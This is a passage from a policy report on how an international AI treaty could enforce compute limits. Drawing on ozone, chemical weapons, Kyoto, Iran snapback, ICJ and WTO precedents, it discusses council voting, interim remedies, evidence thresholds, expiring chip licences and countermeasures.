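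Excluding the accused changes the result under only two of the seven rules. Under consensus or a silence procedure, one loyal ally can still block a decision against A. Under the Montreal Protocol's sensible version of exclusion, an accused party may take part when the committee discusses its case, but no party involved in a case can help draft or adopt the recommendation. The rule does not apply to the annual meeting, which is why the parties needed "consensus minus one" to overrule Russia.

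That practice stops working once the accused country has an ally. At the November 2025 meeting, Czechia nominated itself for a vacant seat on the Implementation Committee after the Eastern European group did not nominate anyone. Russia objected, with Kyrgyzstan's support. More than 20 parties backed Czechia, but the meeting ended without filling the seat. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would each find at least one ally in almost any case against them.

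How a council treats abstentions matters just as much. The OPCW's council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, 28 of 41, to decide a matter of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, usually needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so a government that abstains makes it easier for the others to act and can still tell the accused state that it did not vote against it.

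Silence procedures are useful when members are inattentive or would rather not take a public position. In March 2020 the UN General Assembly, unable to meet in person because of the pandemic, began adopting decisions this way, giving members at least 72 hours to object. This worked for much routine business. But in June Britain, also acting for the United States, India and three other countries, objected to a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because of a phrase associated with China's leadership. A government accused of a breach will nearly always object, so a silence procedure that includes the accused is almost useless for ordering it to stop. The procedure could still work for approving inspectors or extending a deadline.

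The last rule in the table works like the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections, and decisions under it are the hardest to block. An order to delete a model should probably need a qualified majority instead.

### Emergency sessions

A council or conference cannot vote until someone convenes it. Under Article 11 of the Montreal Protocol, any party can request an extraordinary meeting, but at least a third of the parties, currently 66 of 198, must support the request within six months. The parties can also agree to hold one, as they did in November 2025 to settle the dispute over the committee seat.

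The extraordinary meeting took place during a working group's session in Bangkok that was already planned for July 2026, which saved the delegates a separate journey. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026), the meeting opened at 11.10 a.m. on 14 July and closed at noon. By then the Eastern European group had agreed on Azerbaijan, and the parties elected it along with four other members whose election had also been held up. The parties had waited eight months for this 50-minute meeting. An emergency session can quickly confirm an agreement, but the negotiations behind it may take much longer.

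The UN General Assembly can meet much faster. Under a resolution from 1950, an emergency special session can open within 24 hours if nine of the Security Council's 15 members, or a majority of all UN members, request it. No permanent member can veto the request. The Security Council called such a session on Sunday 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it opened the next morning. The Assembly can meet at such short notice because nearly every country keeps diplomats in New York all year. An AI council would also need representatives permanently based in one place, or a secure way to meet remotely.

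The *quorum*, the number of members who must be present, can give a minority another way to block a decision. In the ten-member council, suppose the quorum is two thirds, or seven members. If A, B and the two undecided members stay away, only six attend and the session cannot take place, even though those six could have won a vote under the rule requiring two thirds of votes cast. If A does not count towards the quorum in its own case, the quorum becomes six of nine and the session can go ahead.

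The power to call a session also needs limits. If any member could call one alone, a rival could summon the council every week. If a third of the members had to agree, a council of ten would need four governments on board before anyone had discussed the evidence. A reasonable compromise might be to let any two members call a session, and to give the head of the secretariat the same power, since inspectors may learn of a problem before any government does. In the invented case, Party B noticed the power use on 10 March. With 24 hours' notice, the council could have met on 11 March, about four days before the run crossed the limit.

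### Legitimacy and capture

The main objection to letting a small council decide between full meetings is that states joined an agreement among equals and did not consent to take orders from ten members. Powerful members may also dominate a small body. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which keeps both expertise and the major nuclear powers on the board. An AI council built the same way would almost certainly give permanent seats to the United States and China, the countries whose companies it would most need to supervise.

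Committees usually limit entrenched influence by rotating their members. Members of the ozone committee serve for two years and can serve a second consecutive term, but must then leave for at least a year. The committee loses some experience with each departure. The loss would be greater in AI, where fewer governments have staff who could follow an argument about whether two merged models count as one training run. The nine members of the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, by contrast, are independent experts rather than government representatives, and environmental organisations can nominate candidates.

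Rotating seats and excluding the accused can still leave members who would profit from a penalty on someone else. At the full meeting in 1995, some developing countries pushed for tighter limits on Russia's exports than the committee had proposed. Werksman notes that they were Russia's competitors in a potentially lucrative market. A larger body therefore offers no protection against commercial motives. The problem would be worse in AI, since suspending one country's leading developer would be worth billions to its rivals. But excluding every competitor from the vote might leave a council with very little technical knowledge.

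Written reasons help outsiders judge whether such motives have affected a decision. The CITES guide requires the Standing Committee to explain how it has weighed the country's capacity, the gravity of the problem and the likely effect on conservation. But members complained at its November 2023 meeting that they could not understand why the secretariat had brought certain cases. Scanlon thinks the committee increasingly skips the gentler steps and moves too quickly to sanctions. He reports that compliance took up so much of that week that the committee dropped about 20 other items, and he proposes a separate compliance committee. The parties have since told the Standing Committee to consider how it could handle compliance better and report to the next conference.

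A council will find it harder to publish its reasons when the evidence is secret. The ozone committee leaves confidential information out of its public reports, but any party can ask for the information behind a recommendation if it agrees to keep that information confidential. Few AI companies would accept this arrangement if the information described how they train their models. A council could instead publish its legal reasoning and the operation count, and let a few cleared experts from other parties check the rest.

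Review by the full conference is the most familiar safeguard, but probably the weakest for urgent decisions. A country suspended just after a CITES conference might wait nearly three years for the next one, and the North Korean case suggests that a full meeting may not examine the decision closely. Mexico's suspension ended after 17 days because the secretariat could lift it without waiting for a meeting. A company temporarily ordered to switch off a cluster would benefit far more from a council review within a week or two than from a right to appeal the following year.

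## Interim remedies: temporary orders, suspensions and automatic consequences

An *interim remedy* is a temporary measure that limits harm or restores compliance before a final decision, such as an order to switch off a training cluster until a council can review the case. In the invented case, such an order on 11 March would have stopped the run before it crossed the limit, whereas the committee's recommendation in June could deal only with a finished model. But early orders have to be based on incomplete evidence, so they will sometimes stop a party that has done nothing wrong.

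Interim remedies differ mainly in who can trigger them and how easily somebody can reverse them.

| Remedy | Who triggers it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measures | A court, usually at a state's request | A later order or the final judgment |
| Temporary health recommendations | The head of WHO, after expert advice | Expiry after three months, unless renewed |
| Suspension of voting rights at the OPCW | A two-thirds vote of the conference | Another decision by the parties |
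| Kyoto Protocol trading ban | A compliance body, which must impose it if it finds certain faults | The same body, once the party has fixed the fault |
| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran | Any one participant in the 2015 nuclear deal | A new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto |
| Chip licence that lapses | Nobody, since the licence runs out by itself | A new licence |

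Some effects of an interim remedy last after it ends. A company whose cluster restarts after a two-month pause still has its hardware, but a competitor may have overtaken it. Deleting a model's weights is permanent unless somebody keeps a sealed copy, so a council should normally wait for a final decision before ordering deletion.

### Orders from a court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, takes years to decide most cases. In the meantime, it can order *provisional measures* to protect the rights in dispute. A state requesting them must meet four conditions. The court must appear to have jurisdiction, although it can settle that question later. The rights the state claims must be at least plausible, a condition the court added in 2009. Those rights must face a real risk of irreparable harm, and the matter must be urgent, meaning the harm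 could happen before the final judgment.

Party B could probably have met the last three conditions in the invented case. A ban on unapproved runs gives the other parties a plausible right to object to such a run, a finished model is easy to copy and hard to recall, and on 10 March the run was five days from the limit. Jurisdiction would be harder to establish, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. An AI treaty would need a clause accepting the court's jurisdiction, and governments often leave such clauses out of arms control agreements.

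The court can act very quickly. Arizona arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, in 1982 and later sentenced them to death for murder. The authorities did not tell them before their trial that they had a right to consular help. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and scheduled Walter's execution for 3 March. Germany filed its case at 7.30 p.m. on 2 March, and the court's vice-president wrote to the US government the same day, asking it to act so that any order could still take effect. He met both sides at 9 a.m. the next day. The United States complained that Germany had filed very late and objected to any order without a hearing.

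The International Court of Justice unanimously ordered a stay of execution that day. Its order, *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), explains that the court can order measures on its own initiative and, in extreme urgency, without a hearing. The court had never used this power before.

Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that evening. The US government had forwarded the order to the state's governor, but told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The ICJ had never ruled on whether they were, and states had often disregarded them. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists examples from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. In June 2001 the ICJ held that its provisional measures are binding and, by 13 votes to two, that the United States had breached the 1999 order, according to the court's summary of the judgment. Germany had not asked for compensation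 for that breach, so the declaration was the only consequence.

Making interim orders binding has not made powerful states obey them. Ukraine went to the court two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and 18 days later the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. In February 2024 the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims about the invasion. The order had therefore rested for almost two years on a provisional view that turned out to be wrong. Courts that act early cannot avoid this risk, because a court that first settled every doubt about its jurisdiction would rarely act in time.

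The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea deals with a different delay. States often choose to send disputes under it to arbitration, but appointing the arbitrators can take months. Under Article 290, the disputing states have two weeks to agree on a court that can order temporary measures in the meantime. If they don't agree, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg can order them, provided the arbitral panel would appear to have jurisdiction and the matter is too urgent to wait. Once the panel is in place, it can change or cancel the order. The article lets judges act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to protect the states' own rights. An AI treaty could usefully copy this wider test, since a dangerous model may mostly threaten people in countries outside the dispute.

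In September 2013 Russia seized the Arctic Sunrise, a Greenpeace ship under the Dutch flag, with 30 people on board. The Netherlands started arbitration and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg for interim measures on 21 October. On 22 November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on board once the Netherlands had posted a bond of €3.6 million. Russia refused to take part in the case. An amnesty let the crew leave by the end of December, and Russia released the ship the following June. The tribunal's order came 32 days after the request, which would be too late for a 26-day training run. A duty judge or a small standing panel would have to decide within a day or two, as the International Court of Justice did in LaGrand.

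### Health recommendations that expire

The International Health Regulations let one official, WHO's director-general, start a temporary measure. After consulting a committee of experts, he decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. If it is, he can issue *temporary recommendations* to all countries, on matters such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The country where the outbreak began can present its views to the committee. In July 2022 the director-general declared mpox an emergency, although nine committee members were against doing so and six were in favour.

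WHO's temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The director-general can end them sooner, or change or extend them for up to three months at a time, but they may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency began. They must also be no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. These rules suit a measure based on early evidence, because somebody has to justify keeping it. But the outer limit proved weak during COVID-19. WHO declared the emergency in January 2020 and was still issuing temporary recommendations in January 2023, by which time three assemblies had met. An AI treaty should therefore specify whether a council can get around a time limit by issuing much the same order again.

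The larger weakness is that countries may ignore the advice. After South Africa reported Omicron, governments closed their borders to its travellers although WHO advised against blanket travel bans. A country that goes well beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel must send WHO its scientific reasons within 48 hours, but WHO can only ask it to reconsider. For AI, non-binding advice might be enough to get companies to install a security fix, but it would be a poor way to stop a government-backed training run.

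### Syria: four years to a suspension

A decision by a treaty's members can carry more political weight than an official's advice, but it usually takes longer. Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights just over four years later, on 21 April 2021 (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021).

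| Step | Completed | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding team has reported on all three attacks | 13 June 2018 | 446 (from 24 March 2017) |
| Conference tells the secretariat to identify those responsible | 27 June 2018 | 14 |
| Investigators attribute the attacks to Syria | 8 April 2020 | 651 |
| Council gives Syria 90 days to put matters right | 9 July 2020 | 92 |
| Director-general reports that Syria has not done so | 14 October 2020 | 97 |
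| Conference suspends Syria's rights | 21 April 2021 | 189 |

The whole process took 1,489 days. About three quarters of that time passed before investigators attributed the attacks, partly because the fact-finding team could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN body could assign blame, but Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017, so the parties had to create a replacement. Even with an immediate attribution, the last three steps would have taken 378 days.

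Syria kept its vote throughout, and no interim measure limited its rights during the investigation. This mattered because the breaches continued. The joint body concluded in October 2017 that Syrian forces had used sarin on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April, five days after the last Ltamenah attack.

The suspension passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW. That was 85 per cent of the votes cast, above the required two thirds. If abstentions had counted, support would have been 64 per cent and the motion would have failed. It was the first such penalty since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria lost the right to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office, but it still had to obey the convention and admit inspectors. This was a mild punishment for chemical attacks, though keeping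 an offender inside the treaty and under inspection has advantages over expelling it.

Restoring Syria's rights was also difficult. Under the 2021 decision, the conference could restore them once the director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure the council demanded, including a full declaration of its weapons. The Assad government fell in December 2024. The new government cooperated, but it had inherited incomplete records and perhaps 100 undeclared sites. According to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), in November 2025 the conference let the council restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the council did so on 9 July 2026. Members adopted the decision by consensus,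 and 67 parties sponsored it, DW reported.

A strict condition for lifting a suspension protects against a government that makes token concessions, but it can also punish a successor government for problems it is trying to solve. An AI agreement might do better to restore rights in several smaller steps. For example, a party could regain its vote when it admits inspectors and its access to chips when they finish their inspection.

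### The Kyoto Protocol's trading ban

Parties can save time by agreeing on the consequence before anyone has broken a rule. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries with emission limits could trade emission allowances only if they had a reliable national system for measuring their emissions. The enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee judged whether a country had such a system, and if it found that the country did not, it had to suspend that country's right to trade.

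At the end of 2007, an expert review team reported that Greece was failing to maintain its national system. Expedited procedures applied because the question concerned Greece's right to trade. On 8 February 2008 the branch agreed to invite four experts on national systems to advise it, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2008). UNFCCC's *Décision finale* (2008) records that the branch made a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 6 March and confirmed it on 17 April, leaving Greece time to respond in the six weeks between. This was the first non-compliance ruling since the protocol took effect in 2005, according to Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading*.

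Greece sent revised plans in July and October, and on 27 October it asked the branch to lift the ban. The branch agreed 17 days later, on 13 November, as the Climate Litigation Database records. The ban had lasted just under seven months.

The procedure worked quickly partly because the case was technical and Greece had no strong reason to fight, but the design also helped. The penalty matched the fault, since a country that cannot count its emissions should not sell allowances based on that count. The procedure also set Greece a definite task, and a body could judge within weeks whether Greece had completed it. A comparable rule for AI might bar a party from approving new training runs while its chip register has serious gaps.

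The protocol's heavier penalty worked less well. A country that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of the excess. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and left before the penalty could apply. An automatic consequence is useful only if the accused party cannot escape it by leaving, so the notice period for withdrawal needs to be longer than the compliance procedure.

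### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (JCPOA) lifted UN sanctions and gave any participant the power to bring them back. Under Resolution 2231, a participant that believes another is seriously breaking its commitments can notify the Security Council. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

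Snapback reverses the usual effect of the veto, which lets any one permanent member block new sanctions. Under snapback, a single permanent member can instead block the resolution that would stop sanctions from returning, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no.

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) sent their notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the UN's record of the meeting. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and again got only four votes. The procedure stayed exactly on schedule, with the sanctions due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN*, 2025).

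The E3 gave notice when they did because the snapback power was due to end on 18 October 2025, 51 days later. They had offered Iran an extension if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but they could not wait indefinitely to see what happened. Letting an interim measure expire protects the accused, but a deadline on the power to impose one may have the opposite effect, because it pushes governments to act before they lose the power.

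Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back. China, Iran and Russia (2025) argued in a joint letter that the E3 had no standing to use the mechanism because they had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments. Under that procedure, as Sedehi (2026) describes it in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, a complaint goes to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers, then to an advisory board, for 15 days each, and then back to the commission for five days. The E3 had started this process in 2020, but the commission never met and the later steps never happened. Sedehi also notes that the E3 had once rejected Iran's reasons for cutting back its commitments because Iran had not exhausted the same procedure.

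Britain replied that the resolution requires only a participant's notice. The wording seems to favour the British view, because Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure before giving notice. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, and under the deal an unresolved complaint is grounds for notice only after that procedure has been followed. The dispute over Iran's own non-performance is also complicated, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Iran had begun to breach its limits a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, and most Council members answered that it was no longer a participant. Neither text named anyone to settle such questions, and the states that disagreed about them also had to carry out the result.

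That disagreement has since blocked much of the enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, and a single objection within ten days defeats a proposal. By September 2026 it had no chair and could not work (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). Russia and China had also rejected the eight experts the UN secretariat proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 of the 15 members supported (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions themselves bind every country. Governments that agree can enforce them at home, but Sedehi expects many others to use the legal dispute as a reason not to.

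An AI agreement could use a similar mechanism for chip exports. Parties could suspend their export controls on one another when the agreement took effect, and the controls would return 30 days after a complaint unless a council voted to keep them off. The Iranian case suggests that the treaty should name a judge or panel that can decide within the 30 days whether the complaint is valid, and should appoint the people who monitor the restored controls in advance. Parties should also be able to restore some measures without restoring all of them. Resolution 2231 brought back six earlier resolutions at once and recorded Iran's statement that it would then consider itself free to stop performing the deal. Because no smaller penalty was available, the E3 had to either tolerate the breaches or use a mechanism that would probably end what remained of the deal.

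### When a breach pays until the ruling

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one of the most developed systems of international dispute settlement, but its panels cannot order a member to suspend a disputed measure while they consider it. Its remedies also normally apply only to the future. A losing member has to change its policy, usually within a reasonable period, but does not have to refund what it collected or compensate exporters for lost sales.

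On 20 March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel. The EU had asked for consultations two weeks earlier, and other exporters joined the challenge. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld its main conclusions on 10 November. The EU was ready to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, but President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, before the retaliation began. American steelmakers kept the benefit of 624 days of protection that the WTO had found unlawful.

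The ruling did shorten the tariffs, which Bush had planned to keep for three years. But a government that expected to lose could still gain from a breach. If a breach brings a gain of *g* a month and a ruling takes *T* months, the government gains *gT*, and a remedy that applies only to the future recovers none of it. Interim relief reduces *T*, while a retroactive penalty recovers some of *gT*. WTO panels have almost never tried retroactive penalties. In 2000 a panel told Australia to recover a subsidy from a leather exporter. This went further than even the United States, the complainant, had requested, and later panels did not follow it.

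In July 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop most logging in the ancient Białowieża Forest while it considered whether the logging was legal. Poland kept logging until November, when the court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day and Poland withdrew its heavy machines. The final judgment against Poland came in April 2018. If the court could have acted only then, loggers would have had another winter to cut trees in stands at least a century old. But a global AI agreement would have much less leverage over its members than the EU had over Poland, which belonged to a close political union with a large shared budget.

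The trade model would be even weaker for AI than for steel. Foreign steel can return to the market once a tariff ends, but an order to stop training has no effect once the run is over, because the developer already has the model. Unless the agreement can stop a run before it finishes, it needs a remedy that applies to the finished model, such as sealing its weights or forbidding its use.

### How much evidence to require

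Acting early is a gamble, and a simple rule helps to decide when it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a party is breaking the agreement. If a council acts and the party is innocent, the measure causes a needless cost *C*. If it waits and the party is guilty, the council fails to prevent a harm *H*. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of waiting is *pH*. Acting is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

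*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If *C* = 1 and *H* = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the council should act if it thinks a breach is more than 10 per cent likely. The standard for a final penalty is far higher because a wrongful penalty is much worse than a wrongful interim order. Someone who thinks that punishing one innocent person is as bad as letting ten guilty people go free has *C* = 10 and *H* = 1, and should require a probability above 91 per cent.

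Reversible measures lower the threshold because they reduce *C*. If the council can undo 80 per cent of the cost of a mistaken measure, *C* falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold falls from 10 to about 2 per cent. A measure that prevents only part of the harm raises the threshold. If it prevents half, *H* falls to 4.5 and, with *C* at 1, the threshold rises to 18 per cent.

In the invented case, suppose each of the 100,000 chips costs $2 an hour. Keeping them idle costs $4.8 million a day, so a five-day pause for inspectors costs $24 million. If the pause would prevent $1 billion of harm from a prohibited model, the threshold is 24/1,024, or about 2.3 per cent. Deleting the finished model would waste 26 days of computing, worth about $125 million, which gives a threshold of 11 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because the company would also lose time and revenue.

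Under this rule, when the probability of a breach is exactly 10 per cent, nine out of ten orders would stop a party that was complying. Each order might still be justified, but governments would soon resent the mistakes, and some might leave the agreement. A council should therefore count lost support for the treaty as part of *C*.

A harder problem is that parties will disagree about *H*. Someone who believes a model could kill everyone will give *H* an enormous value, which pushes the threshold close to zero and seems to justify stopping any large run on the slightest suspicion. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology will reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A council is unlikely to settle this disagreement during an emergency, but the parties could avoid some of it by agreeing in the treaty on what evidence each measure requires. For example, they could agree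 that an unexplained rise in power use justifies a five-day pause but not a three-month ban on chip sales.

Accusations are also weak evidence when the accuser benefits from them. Suppose that 5 per cent of large runs break the rules, and that rivals report 80 per cent of these breaches but also 10 per cent of compliant runs. A reported run then has about a 30 per cent chance of being a breach (0.04/0.135), which is above the 10 per cent threshold. If rivals instead report 60 per cent of compliant runs to slow competitors down, the chance falls to under 7 per cent (0.04/0.61), and the council should not act on the report alone. Penalties for abusive complaints therefore help the council as well as the accused, because they make an honest report more informative.

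### Pauses, monitoring and chip sales

The least disruptive interim remedy is extra monitoring. An operator could send hourly power readings, keep its logs under seal or let inspectors stay on site. This puts little burden on an honest operator and can quickly raise or lower *p*, but it does not stop a run. It is therefore most useful when the run still has some time left, or when combined with a pause.

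Pausing a training run is unusually easy to reverse technically. Developers regularly save checkpoints in case hardware fails, so a stopped run can restart from the last one and lose perhaps a few hours of work. The main drawback is delay, which grows every day and is a good reason to keep the first pause short. Outsiders can verify a pause fairly easily if the whole site shuts down, because its power use falls. If the operator keeps some chips running for customers, inspectors need to see which ones.

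Withholding chips is a slower and less targeted remedy. The parties that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could stop shipments to a party under suspicion, much as members of CITES stop trading with a country after a committee's recommendation. This would make the next run harder, but it would not have affected the hypothetical run, which used chips the company already owned. It is also not fully reversible, since a buyer that loses its place in the queue may wait months for a replacement order.

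The following values are only illustrative, but they show how the same rule can give very different answers for each measure.

| Measure | Cost if wrongful (*C*) | Harm prevented if justified (*H*) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring for a month | 0.05 | 2 | 2% |
| Pausing a run for a week | 0.5 | 8 | 6% |
| Withholding chips for three months | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Deleting a model | 9 | 9 | 50% |

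A council could start near the top and move down as evidence accumulated. In the invented case, the power readings might have justified the first two measures on 11 March, and the inspectors' report would have justified much more.

### Chip licences that lapse

All these remedies need somebody to act, and the operator has to obey or the exporter has to cooperate. A more radical idea is to build an automatic limit into the chip, so that it works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence would be a short digital message with a signature that only the licensing authority can produce. The chip would check the signature, count down the time or number of operations allowed, and then slow down or stop unless the operator loaded a new licence. If the site had no internet connection, the new licence could arrive on a memory stick.

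Under this arrangement a council only has to refuse a renewal, rather than order a suspected violator to stop. Finke contrasts ordinary agreements, where a violation might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, with a scenario in which the parties collectively hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Finke's recommendations assume that states do not have such keys, which seems right for any agreement in the next few years.

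The shorter the licence, the faster the remedy works. If the council in the invented case had decided on 11 March to stop renewing, monthly licences could have kept the chips running until 10 April, two weeks after the run ended. With weekly licences, the chips would have stopped by 18 March, when the run was at most about 20 per cent over the limit. With daily licences, they would have stopped on 12 March, in time. But short licences are more fragile. If a cyberattack disabled the licensing authority for two days, daily licences would expire and shut down every compliant data centre in the world, including those that serve hospitals.

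Control of the signatures would be just as contentious. If every major party had to sign each licence, the United States and China could each shut down the other's AI industry at the start of a crisis. If any one signature were enough, a violator could license its own chips. The chip could instead require, say, three signatures out of five, but that would bring back the problem of voting rules, except that a deadlock would now stop the chips instead of letting them run. Few governments would accept such licensing for chips that their armed forces or banks depend on, so an agreement would probably have to limit it to large training clusters.

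Parts of the technology already exist. Modern AI chips can check that their control software comes from the manufacturer, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a licensing system for Nvidia's H100 chip that would need only a software update, provided that the chip's existing security holds up. But a state that owns the chips can open them in a laboratory, look for flaws and tamper with the counter, and once one attack works, it can use the same method on all its chips of that type. The system would need years of hostile testing before several rival states trusted it. It would also not cover the millions of older chips already in use unless their owners agreed to install the update.

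The politics are also difficult. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied this, and argued the following month that a built-in "kill switch" would help hackers. Its objection has some force, because attackers could target any mechanism that can stop chips remotely. A licence that expires offline is safer than a remote off switch because an attacker cannot trigger it by sending a signal to the chip, but they could still steal the signing keys or prevent renewals.

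### Protection against mistakes and abuse

A council that acts on a 5 or 10 per cent chance of a breach needs ways to correct its mistakes quickly. An expiry date is the simplest. A pause could lapse after seven days, and the council could extend it only if inspectors had found something new or the operator had kept them out. Without the second condition, a violator could refuse entry and wait for the order to run out. An emergency change to the training limit would also rest on early evidence, so it would need an expiry date too.

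A council should give reasons for an interim order even when it acts quickly. The LaGrand judges had their order ready in a day, yet they explained in numbered paragraphs why they thought they had jurisdiction, what harm they expected and why they could not wait. A council could do the same in two pages. The accused party could then see what evidence might get the order lifted, and the council would find it harder to change its justification later.

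A hearing before the order is fairer, but it gives a violator a chance to hide evidence or speed up its work. When there is no time, the hearing can come afterwards. The party might have a right to be heard within 72 hours of the order by members who had not requested it. This would have met much of the American objection in LaGrand. The court could have lifted the stay if a later hearing had shown that Germany was wrong, but nobody could have undone the execution.

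Treaties neglect compensation more than any other safeguard. Resolution 2231 at least protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, provided the work complied with the deal and the resolutions. The ICJ has no regular procedure for compensating a state that obeys an interim order and then wins the case. The law-of-the-sea tribunal came closer when it required the Netherlands, which had requested the measure, to put money at risk by posting a bond.

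If an accuser must post a bond covering the full cost *C* of a wrongful pause, it will request a pause only when its own expected benefit exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same comparison the council ought to make. But a rival may also gain from delaying an innocent competitor, and a small state may not have $24 million to risk on a five-day pause. A common fund could pay for wrongful pauses requested in good faith, with the accuser liable only if it had invented or concealed evidence. Large developers could finance the fund through a small fee on each licensed cluster. At $5 million a day, even ten mistaken week-long pauses a year would cost about $350 million, a modest sum for an industry that spends hundreds of billions on computing.

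## Countermeasures and referral to the Security Council

An interim order requires a council or court with the power to make it. If an agreement has no such body, or its members cannot agree, a party can still respond alone under general international law. The members can also refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on any country. A party acting alone can respond within days, while referral has usually taken months or years.

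The mildest lawful response is *retorsion*, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as cancelling voluntary aid. *Suspension* releases a state from some or all of its obligations under a treaty that another party has seriously broken. A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take temporarily to make another state stop a breach.

### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, allows suspension only after a *material breach*. A material breach is either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. This question would arise if a training run exceeded an AI treaty's compute limit by 1 per cent.

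If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one lets the other suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If a breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of them can suspend its own obligations. Disarmament is the usual example, since a country that has given up its weapons is in a very different position once its neighbour rearms. A limit on training would probably qualify for the same reason, so a single violation could let every party lawfully start a large training run.

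The procedure under Article 65 is slow. A party must notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency", which the convention does not define. If anyone objects, the parties must first seek a peaceful settlement. A 26-day training run seems clearly urgent, but a party that cut the wait short could expect a dispute. The convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, and an AI treaty should do so. It could at least shorten the notice period and list obligations that no party may suspend.

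### The limits on countermeasures

A countermeasure excuses a state's temporary failure to perform an obligation that remains in force, unlike suspension, which releases the state from the obligation. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules in Articles 49 to 54. They were written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, and are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). But courts and governments widely treat the main rules on countermeasures as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

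A countermeasure must respond to an actual breach and target only the state responsible. Its purpose must be to make that state comply or repair the harm, not to punish it. Before acting, the injured state must demand compliance, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can do all this on the same day. It must choose reversible measures as far as possible, and it must end them once the other state has complied. If the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures unless the other state is obstructing the court. Countermeasures may never involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the protection of diplomats.

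A state that must take countermeasures urgently to preserve its rights can skip the notice and the offer to negotiate, but it must still first demand that the other state comply. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) gives the example of a government that could empty its foreign bank accounts as soon as it heard that a freeze was coming. A developer could copy a model's weights to another country at least as quickly, so the exception could matter a great deal for AI.

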